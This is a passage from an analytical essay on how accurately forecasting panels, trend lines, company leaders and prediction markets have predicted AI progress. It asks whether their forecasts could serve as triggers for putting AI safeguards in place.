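| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A safeguard trigger set at 10% would not have fired on either group's 2022 forecast for the Olympiad.

The experts' forecasts were closer on all four. They may have known more about AI, but experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60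 million from experts. So part of the experts' advantage on AI may come from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which improves forecasts only when the field does move fast.

The tournament's results also weigh against choosing a panel by its record. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so keeping only the most accurate forecasters would not have helped a developer decide between those who put the risk at 0.1% and those who put it at 10%.

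Another tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a similar pattern. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They did better than chance, but AI was harder for them to predict than other subjects. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions of the same numerical type. Higher scores are better, and spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero.

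### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most recent broad check is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), which compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. It found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were, for the most part, slightly too optimistic.

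Todd included his own predictions, some of which he had made as a member of the LEAP panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
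| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist missed by more.

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over research unusually fast, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

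Todd picked his examples and did not compute a score for each group, so his ranking is less rigorous than the tournament's. Most forecasters were also right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. But the misses he lists are hard to explain by selection alone. On several measures, the record score passed the forecast months before the deadline, and because a record can only rise, those forecasts were already certain to be too low.

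### The Millennium Problem

In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's Claude model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification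 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The Brier score for a 5% forecast of an event that happens is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. But forecasters had missed on the same subject before, by wider margins. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected producing new insights to be harder for models than solving difficult problems with known answers.

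The wording of such a question could decide whether a trigger fires. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so a judge who counted only unaided work by AI might not accept the proof. The question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was looser and covered AI that would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Problem. Todd says formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so a question that required it could stay open long after the forecast year ended.

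### A survey that did better

Some forecasters have predicted AI benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were somewhat too low on a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%) and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (88% against 80.9%). Their only large miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, for which they forecast 62% and the result was 82%.

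An announcement made while the survey was open helped the forecasters. OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score was above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. A trigger based on the earlier answers would have been out of date within weeks, which is a reason to let a panel revise its forecast whenever a new model appears.

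The same respondents also made forecasts that were much closer to predicting a threshold crossing. OpenAI's safety framework at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and the survey organisers asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. Answering 50% to each question would have scored 0.25.

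Three questions are too few to measure forecasting skill, but the forecasts were furthest off on the rating that matters most for safeguards. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted models could give novices real help with weapons. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report such a result.

### Google DeepMind's early experiment

For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for abilities such as breaking into computer systems and self-proliferation (obtaining resources and keeping copies of themselves running without human help). It also hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, an organisation of forecasters with strong records, to give probability distributions over the dates when models would acquire such abilities. The forecasters disagreed substantially on every scenario, and their published reasons were brief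 points rather than complete arguments or forecasting models.

AI capabilities have since advanced quickly in the areas the Swift Centre was asked about. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% in a year, and OpenAI raised its own ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. Neither development settles the forecasts about Google DeepMind's tests, because the companies measure different things. To learn from the experiment, Google DeepMind would have to run the same tests on each new model and publish the results beside the forecasts. Keeping the tests the same is hard while models improve and testers find better ways to draw out their abilities.

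The forecasts did not bind Google DeepMind to anything, and they would have been an unreliable basis for an obligation because individual forecasters disagreed so widely.

### LEAP and the search for better forecasters

Many of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or later, so the evidence on its accuracy comes mainly from benchmarks whose scores rose early. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years ahead of the forecast.

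That score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added less to what AI as a whole could do than the scores suggest. Todd's figure of 53% for the end of 2025 is higher, possibly because the site changes its problems over time. By either figure, the median expert's forecast was far too low.

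The panel was no more accurate about the length of software tasks. Its spring forecasts implied that the benchmark would slightly more than double by the end of the year, from 1.5 hours in April 2026, but it doubled within 18 days.

Experts and superforecasters who answered surveys in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Superforecasters also no longer always expect slower progress than experts. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

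The institute wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other questions. Forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. But if AI moves faster than expected in general, the most bullish forecasters will look the most skilful on every benchmark. A developer would need to check the chosen forecasters on questions where the bullish answer was wrong. Epoch AI's data are some evidence that accuracy is not just bullishness, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on 2025's questions than those who expected them later.

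### Why the forecasts were too slow

Habit is one likely reason forecasters underestimate AI progress. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere argues that people who become good at short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than they seem to. Expecting slow change helps them forecast most elections and treaties, but it makes them less accurate about a technology that improves every few months. Scoring can reinforce the habit, because until a rare catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who says 0% every year scores better than one who correctly says 2%.

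Feedback is also slow, because forecasters can't find out how accurate they were on a question about 2030 until 2030. Many forecasters are hobbyists who answer many questions, so they spend little time on each. Some of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had reasoned only that the benchmark was hard, without looking at how quickly scores were rising.

Limited knowledge of AI only partly explains the inaccurate forecasts. It is consistent with the tournament, where experts gave the AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI experts have also predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But the researchers who expected a Millennium Problem to be solved in about 2054 were experts who had published at leading conferences.

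Todd attributes his mistakes to how he read the data. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also assumed that if a benchmark score had risen from 2% to 4%, it would later rise from 10% to 12% in the same amount of time. If scores double at a steady rate, it would rise from 10% to 20%.

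Progress may since have sped up again, and this surprised even people who expected rapid change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

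Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts, since good forecasters with sound methods will sometimes be wrong. Whether bad luck can explain the tournament's four AI results depends on how closely they were related. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. But they were not independent, and one unexpected burst of progress could have produced them all. In that case, the combined chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%, and the higher figure is large enough that their errors could well be bad luck.

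Forecasts from 2022, 2025 and 2026 all predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, even though the later forecasters could see the earlier errors. This repetition makes bad luck a less likely explanation. A developer that uses a panel should probably assume that benchmark results will arrive earlier than the panel predicts, though nobody knows how much earlier.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on effects

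Assuming that everything will happen sooner than predicted would not correct forecasters' errors, because they have overestimated some of AI's practical effects. Language models helped novices in the laboratory much less in the Active Site trial than forecasters had expected. Epoch AI's respondents also overestimated public concern about technology. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Revenue is an exception among the practical effects. The same respondents forecast $16 billion for three leading AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion.

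If a panel expects models to pass tests later than they do but overestimates the uplift that follows, the two errors can offset each other in the estimate used for a trigger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel must estimate the chance that within a year a model will pass a virology test and also enable novices to do the laboratory work. The panel gives a 10% chance of the test result and a 50% chance of real uplift if it occurs, while the true figures are 60% and 10%. The panel's combined estimate is 5%, close to the true 6%, despite the large error in each part.

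| | Panel | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes the test within a year | 10% | 60% |
| Real uplift, if a model passes | 50% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 6% |

The panel's overall forecast is nearly right, but only because its errors cancel. Once a model passes the test, the probability of passing becomes 100%. The panel's estimate of real uplift then jumps from 5% to 50%, while the true chance rises from 6% to 10%. If the developer must act at 20%, the trigger fires when the test result arrives, which leaves no lead time, and the estimate behind it is five times too high.

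A trigger based on the test alone has a different problem. The developer does nothing because the panel's forecast of 10% is below the 20% threshold, although the true chance is 60%. An organiser can reduce both problems by collecting the two forecasts separately and replacing each with a measurement as soon as one exists. However, the evidence for the overestimate of uplift comes mostly from one trial of models from mid-2025, and the overestimate may be smaller for newer models.

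### What three years' delay does to a trigger

The effect of a late panel depends on how the trigger uses its forecast. All the numbers in the following example are invented. In January 2027, a panel gives these probabilities for the year in which a model will first cross some capability threshold:

| Year | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
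| Probability | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Each January the panel rules out the years that have passed without a crossing and otherwise keeps its original forecast. By January 2032, for example, it has ruled out years to which it originally gave a total probability of 6%, so the chance of a crossing during 2032 rises from 10% to 10/94, or 10.6%.

One developer promises to start on safeguards when the panel's median date is less than a year away, which means waiting for a 50% chance that the event happens within a year. The original median falls in 2034, but the median moves back each year the event doesn't happen. In January 2034 the chance for the coming year is 39% (26/66), so the trigger doesn't fire until January 2035, when the chance is 62.5% (25/40). Another developer acts at a 10% chance within a year, and its trigger fires in January 2032.

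Suppose that crossings happen in the middle of a year and safeguards take eight months to build. A trigger that fires in January then gives too little time for a crossing in the same year, but enough for any later one. If the panel is three years late, the true probabilities are the same ones moved forward to 2027–2034, and the triggers perform as follows:

| Trigger | Fires in January | Safeguards ready if the panel is right | Safeguards ready if the panel is three years late |
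|---|---|---|---|
| Median within a year | 2035 | 15% | 0% |
| 10% chance within a year | 2032 | 84% | 15% |
| 10% chance within four years | 2029 | 100% | 84% |

The median trigger does badly even with an accurate panel, firing after the crossing in 60% of cases. With a late panel, it never fires before the crossing. The 10% trigger works well with an accurate panel, but with a late panel it does no better than the median trigger with an accurate one.

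False alarms are more common when the panel is right than when it is late. If the panel is right and the 10% trigger fires, the chance that no crossing will follow that year is 89%, and the developer waits an average of 2.7 years for the crossing. If the panel is late and no crossing has yet occurred, the true chance of a crossing that year is 62.5%, so the chance of a false alarm is only 37.5%. Few false alarms from a 10% trigger are therefore a reason to suspect that the panel is late.

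The third trigger corrects for the delay by using a longer forecast. In January 2029 the panel still sees no chance of a crossing that year, so no rule based on a one-year forecast could take effect. But it gives a 16% chance of a crossing by the end of 2032, which meets the trigger's threshold of 10% within four years. If the panel is right, however, the developer has to keep up its preparations for an average of five and a half years before the crossing.

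A real panel would also revise its forecasts in response to news, as LEAP's members did, so its later forecasts would be less wrong than those in the example. These revisions would help most if signs of the crossing appeared gradually. A jump like the one from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath leaves little time to respond, however quickly the panel revises its forecast.

### Trend lines as an alternative

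A developer could extrapolate current trends instead of consulting a panel. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than the trend rule.

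That result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmarks poorly. The better evidence for trend lines comes from forecasters who trusted them. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) attributes the best records on AI capabilities largely to a willingness to believe steep trends even when they imply outcomes that sound like science fiction. Todd forecast a six-hour software task for the end of 2026, while most others forecast three hours. A line that started at 1.5 hours in April and doubled every four months (an illustrative rate) would also reach six hours in December.

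Forecasters who extrapolate trends still have to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025, they could have extended either the slower trend from before 2024 or the faster one since, with very different results. Even a steep trend line can be too low, as happened with revenue. Many of Epoch AI's respondents expected it to grow two- or threefold in a year. Threefold growth from the true starting point of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Trend lines also need a series of past measurements, and none exists for novices making viruses or for attacks on power grids. Where a benchmark does provide measurements, trend lines stop being useful as scores near the maximum. Nardo adds that the same methods have worked much less well on politics and the economy, which will increasingly determine how AI develops.

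For a trigger based on a benchmark with a long history, a trend line is cheaper than a panel and at least as well supported. It is also easier to audit, because anyone can repeat the calculation. A panel is more useful when there is little data, or for judging which of two plausible trend lines is right.

### Company leaders' forecasts

Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. He suggests that assuming whatever leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Leaders see unreleased models and know how much computing power their companies are about to use. Their errors are also less dangerous for a trigger, because they predict crossings too early rather than too late. If a leader predicts a crossing in six months and it takes 18, a developer that needs eight months for safeguards will have them ready ten months before the crossing.

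AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a stricter standard and reports less favorable results. By September 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions about AI and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than what leaders expect in private. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, so its results are compatible with Todd's verdict.

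AI company leaders have a reason to sound optimistic, because their companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress. They might be less open about their forecasts if an early date obliged them to pay for safeguards. A trigger based on their forecasts would also return the decision about when safeguards apply to the developer. Outsiders can still use these forecasts to check a panel's estimates. If a chief executive tells investors to expect a capability within a year and the panel puts the chance at 2%, the organisers should ask the panellists to explain the difference before the developer relies on the panel's estimate.

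## Prediction markets as a source of triggers

Employees of AI companies often know more about upcoming models than any outside panel does, but they have little to gain from telling a regulator. On a prediction market, they and anyone else with relevant knowledge could earn money by trading on it, and the regulator could read the resulting forecast from the price.

The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In an example from the exchange Polymarket, a trader buys a YES contract for 40 cents. She gains 60 cents if the event happens and loses 40 cents if it doesn't, so she profits on average if the true probability is above 40%. A trader who thinks the probability is lower can buy a NO contract for about 60 cents, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The price moves until buyers and sellers balance, which is why people read it as a probability.

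A regulator could turn a prediction market price into a trigger by requiring safeguards whenever a contract on, say, a $10 billion AI-enabled cyberattack trades above 10 cents. The rule would have to name the exchange and the contract, and define how the price is measured. If the highest bid is 4 cents and the lowest offer is 14 cents, the midpoint is 9 cents, but the latest trade may have been at 14. Using an average over several weeks would make an accidental trigger less likely but would reduce lead time somewhat.

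Markets can respond faster than panels. LEAP's surveys stay open for about three weeks, while a market price can change within minutes of a new test result. Traders also have more reason to be careful. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, point out that economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey were paid to take part but had essentially nothing at stake, whereas traders risk their own money.

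A market can also draw on information that its organisers would not think to ask for. A virologist who has watched a model solve a difficult laboratory problem can trade on that, and so can an engineer who knows that a data centre is running late. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising important markets because they could bring out private information from inside AI companies.

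However, *Evidence Markets* (2026) notes that current markets reveal what the crowd believes but not why. Panellists can write down their reasons. If a developer had to delay a product because a contract reached 11 cents, both the developer and a court would want to know which danger traders had in mind.

### Why the price of a distant disaster can be wrong

Traders correct a wrong price only if doing so earns them more than investing elsewhere. Suppose a YES contract pays $1 if AI causes some catastrophe within five years, a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and the true probability of the catastrophe is 0.5%. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on the money they tie up. A dollar in five years is then worth 1/1.04⁵, or 82.2 cents, today. A YES contract is therefore worth 0.005 × 82.2 = 0.4 cents, and a NO contract is worth 0.995 × 82.2 = 81.8 cents.

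If the true probability is 0.5%, buying NO is worthwhile only when YES costs more than about 18 cents, since a NO contract costs $1 minus the YES price. Buying YES is worthwhile only when it costs less than 0.4 cents. Any price in between can persist even if every trader knows the true probability, so a trigger set at 10 cents could fire on a risk of 0.5%.

It could also miss a large change. If the true probability rose tenfold, to 5%, any price from about 4 to 22 cents could persist. A price of 8 cents could persist both before and after the rise, so the rise might give no one a reason to trade.

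Some exchanges now pay interest on open positions, which narrows the range a great deal. Kalshi introduced a rate of 4.05% on both cash and positions, and by March 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in certain markets. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, these included the 2028 US presidential election and leadership changes in countries such as Russia and China. With a true probability of 0.5% over five years and 4% available elsewhere, the effect is roughly this:

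| Interest on positions | YES prices that can persist |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 18 cents |
| 3.5% a year | 0.5 to 3 cents |
| 4% a year | about 0.5 cents |

Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader can't count on them for five years. Even with 3.5% interest, a trigger set at 1% would lie inside the range. Shorter contracts also help, but they give less warning. For a one-year contract with a true probability of 0.1%, the range without interest runs from 0.1 to 4 cents.

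Paying traders interest on their stakes doesn't make a contract on human extinction useful. A trader who buys YES for 1 cent loses the cent if humanity survives and can't collect the dollar if it doesn't. The contract is worthless to her even if she considers extinction likely, so a low price wouldn't show that extinction is unlikely. An organiser would have to ask about smaller disasters or earlier signs of danger, and then judge separately how they relate to extinction.

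The price may be too high for smaller disasters. A company that would lose heavily in a cyberattack might pay 5 cents for a contract worth 2 cents, as insurance. Fradkin and colleagues mention such hedging as a source of bias. They also note that when few people trade, prices are noisy, the gap between bids and offers is wide, and nobody can buy or sell much without moving the price.

### Contracts that depend on a release

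When a price triggers safeguards, they change the probability of the event that traders are betting on. Suppose an attack has a 15% chance of happening without safeguards and a 3% chance with them, and the developer must add them if the price of a $1 contract on the attack passes 10 cents. Above 10 cents, traders expect safeguards, so the contract is worth only 3 cents and they sell. Below 10 cents, they expect none, so it is worth 15 cents and they buy. The price would probably stay near 10 cents, and the regulator could not work out either probability from it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that governing by market has a basic flaw, because it confuses markets that only predict an outcome with markets that influence it.

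A conditional contract avoids this circle by covering only the case without safeguards. Traders bet on the question "If a company releases model X without safeguard Y, will Z happen?" If the company releases the model without the safeguard, the contract pays $1 if Z happens and nothing otherwise. If the company doesn't release the model, or releases it with the safeguard, traders get their money back.

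Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, shows how much a conditional forecasting question must specify. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI offers general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards such as identity checks for high-risk biology queries. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029. Access to GPT-7 must also have been a necessary or substantial cause, which would be hard to settle. Fradkin and colleagues reject contracts about what AI has "caused" because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

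The refund rule also weakens the incentive to trade. If the company has a one-in-twenty chance of releasing the model without safeguards, a trader who has studied the question will just get her money back nineteen times out of twenty. A regulator who banned such releases would make refunds almost certain. Alexander reports that exchanges have been slow to try conditional contracts, partly because refunds are awkward and partly because sports betting attracts more customers.

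### Why a conditional price need not show the effect of a release

Conditional prices share a weakness of other conditional forecasts, which is that the company's decision is itself evidence about the model. In the following invented example, a company's private tests show whether a new model is weak or strong at biology. Outsiders know how the company tends to behave, but not the test result:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
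|---|---|---|
| Probability, as outsiders see it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the company releases it without safeguards | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster without safeguards | 0.1% | 4% |
| Chance of disaster with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% |

If the company releases the model without safeguards, there is a 90% chance that the model is weak. The chance of disaster in that case is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%. If the company adds safeguards, there is a 90% chance that the model is strong, and the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%. Well-informed traders would therefore price the two contracts at about 0.5 and 0.9 cents, and a naive reader would conclude that safeguards nearly double the risk of disaster.

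The safeguards actually reduce the chance of disaster. If the company released the model without them regardless of the test results, the chance would be 2.05%, the average of 0.1% and 4%. If it always used safeguards, the chance would be 0.55%. A trigger set at 1% on the contract for release without safeguards would not fire, even though releasing that way regardless of the test results would carry about twice that risk.

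The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, states the general problem in statistical notation. A conditional market estimates P(Z | release), the probability of Z given that a release occurs. A regulator needs P(Z | do(release)), the probability of Z if somebody makes the release happen. The two can differ because a correlation need not be causal. For example, people with high vitamin D levels live longer, but the vitamin isn't the cause.

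Dynomight also argues that letting the market make the decision would not help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back, and if they discover that it always lands heads, she will win.

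In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, quotes Dynomight's account of a real market on these two coins. The organiser revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Traders had priced B far above A, and the prices became accurate only by the end. Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before the decision. He would let people who have the decision-maker's information trade, and announce the timing of a decision just before making it. If the right time is uncertain, the organisers can run a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

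AI companies often work in the order Hanson warns against, because they keep testing a model until shortly before its release. His remedy would work in the example above. An employee who knew the model was strong would buy the contract without safeguards at any price up to 4 cents, and the 1% trigger would fire, but she would be trading on confidential information.

The remaining fix is to make some decisions at random, as in a medical trial. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always taking the option with the best price can reward dishonest forecasts, whereas a partly random rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy, even if it chooses the best-looking option most of the time. For dangerous models, a regulator would occasionally have to let a company release one without safeguards even though traders thought it unsafe. It is hard to imagine a regulator doing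 this with a model that could help start an epidemic. Random decisions might be acceptable for smaller choices, such as whether trusted defenders get a new model two or four months before everyone else.

### The AI markets of 2026

Parisi reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* that traders exchange tens of billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. Little of that trading is on questions like those above. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* finds that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of the volume on Polymarket. It is unclear how much of the rest concerns AI, or whether any well-traded contract covers a dangerous capability.

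Fradkin and colleagues describe Polymarket's AI questions as coarse, and give the example of which company will have the best model by the end of June. A contract like that ranks companies against one another, so its price could stay the same while every company's model became more dangerous.

Two other well-known forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, have no cash market of this kind. Manifold traders use play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn scores, and some contests carry prizes. A Metaculus employee, commenting on Fradkin and colleagues' essay, described a tournament on how AI will affect jobs with a prize pool of $35,000, $30,000 of it for accuracy. Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to contribute. Forecasters on these sites don't forgo interest by tying up money in a position, but they also can't earn a large sum by correcting a wrong forecast.

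### Paying for a market

Fradkin and colleagues want AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists to pay for markets on AI's effects. They focus on jobs and wages, but also propose contracts on benchmarks and other measures of capability. They argue that such markets don't arise by themselves because traders avoid thin markets, which keeps them thin. Firms also have little demand so far for insurance against AI's effects on the labour market.

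A sponsor can break this circle by paying people who post offers to buy and sell. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* already does this, with daily payments. A sponsor can also put up money for others to trade against, and accept the risk of losing it. Fradkin and colleagues point to Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which limits that loss. Under this rule, a program is always ready to trade. Someone who raises the price from *p* to *q* loses *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if the event does not happen and gains *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if it does. The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger value makes the price harder to move.

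Suppose a sponsor sets *b* at $100,000 for a contract on a cyber disaster, starting at 1 cent. A researcher discovers that the true probability is 10% and buys until the price reaches 10 cents. She loses $9,531 if there is no disaster and gains $230,259 if there is one, for an expected profit of $14,448. That might pay for a few weeks of investigation. The sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln(1/0.01), or about $460,500. However, someone who only wanted to set off a 10-cent trigger could do so with the same small stake of $9,531.

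Fradkin and colleagues call it an open question how much sponsorship a market needs to produce an accurate price. Sponsorship also does little for a badly chosen contract. Fradkin and colleagues require an outcome that anyone can check, a data series that continues in the same form, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough public interest to attract trading. US employment statistics meet the first three conditions, but a developer's announcement that it has crossed a capability threshold does not, because the developer controls the announcement.

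Contracts on benchmarks come closer, but their terms need to specify the test setup. Fradkin and colleagues suggest contracts on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A contract on whether any model would score 90% by the end of the year could have paid out under the adapted setup but not the standard one.

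### Markets inside AI companies

Abaluck suggests that AI companies could run markets for their own staff and give employees seed money that they would have to trade. The required trading would make up for the small number of traders, and keeping the market internal would let employees use what they know about unreleased models without revealing it to competitors. If a company gave 200 employees $500 each, the market would cost $100,000 plus administration, compared with about $61,500 in basic pay for one LEAP survey. The company could use the same $100,000 for many questions over a year.

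Employees would need protection, because few people would bet openly that their manager's project will fail a safety test. The stakes would also need to be small, so that nobody could profit much from making a test go badly. But many employees own shares in the company, and a $50 win on the internal market would give someone with a million dollars in shares little reason to push up a price that would delay the next product.

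A price from a company's internal prediction market is more useful for warning managers than for binding them. If managers choose the questions, select the traders and decide who sees the results, the developer controls the trigger. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing the questions and receiving the prices directly, but it would still have to trust the company to let staff trade freely.

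### Trading on inside knowledge

The people best able to correct a price on a public exchange often have a duty to keep what they know confidential. The argument for letting them trade is that their trades make the price more accurate. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want information. By that argument, it would help a regulator who watches a price for signs of danger.

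That argument is incomplete, because the regulator also needs the other traders. If outsiders expect to lose to employees, they will demand better prices or leave, and the market will become thinner. An employee also has a reason to wait for the most favourable price before trading, and meanwhile to keep what she knows from colleagues who might warn the public for free.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees regulated event contracts, generally prohibit trading on private information only if the trader deceptively obtained or used the information in breach of a duty to its source. Exchanges may have stricter rules. Levin and colleagues distinguish this misuse of information from trading by people who can influence the event. An AI company's employee could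 do both, for example by betting on a release date and then delaying the release.

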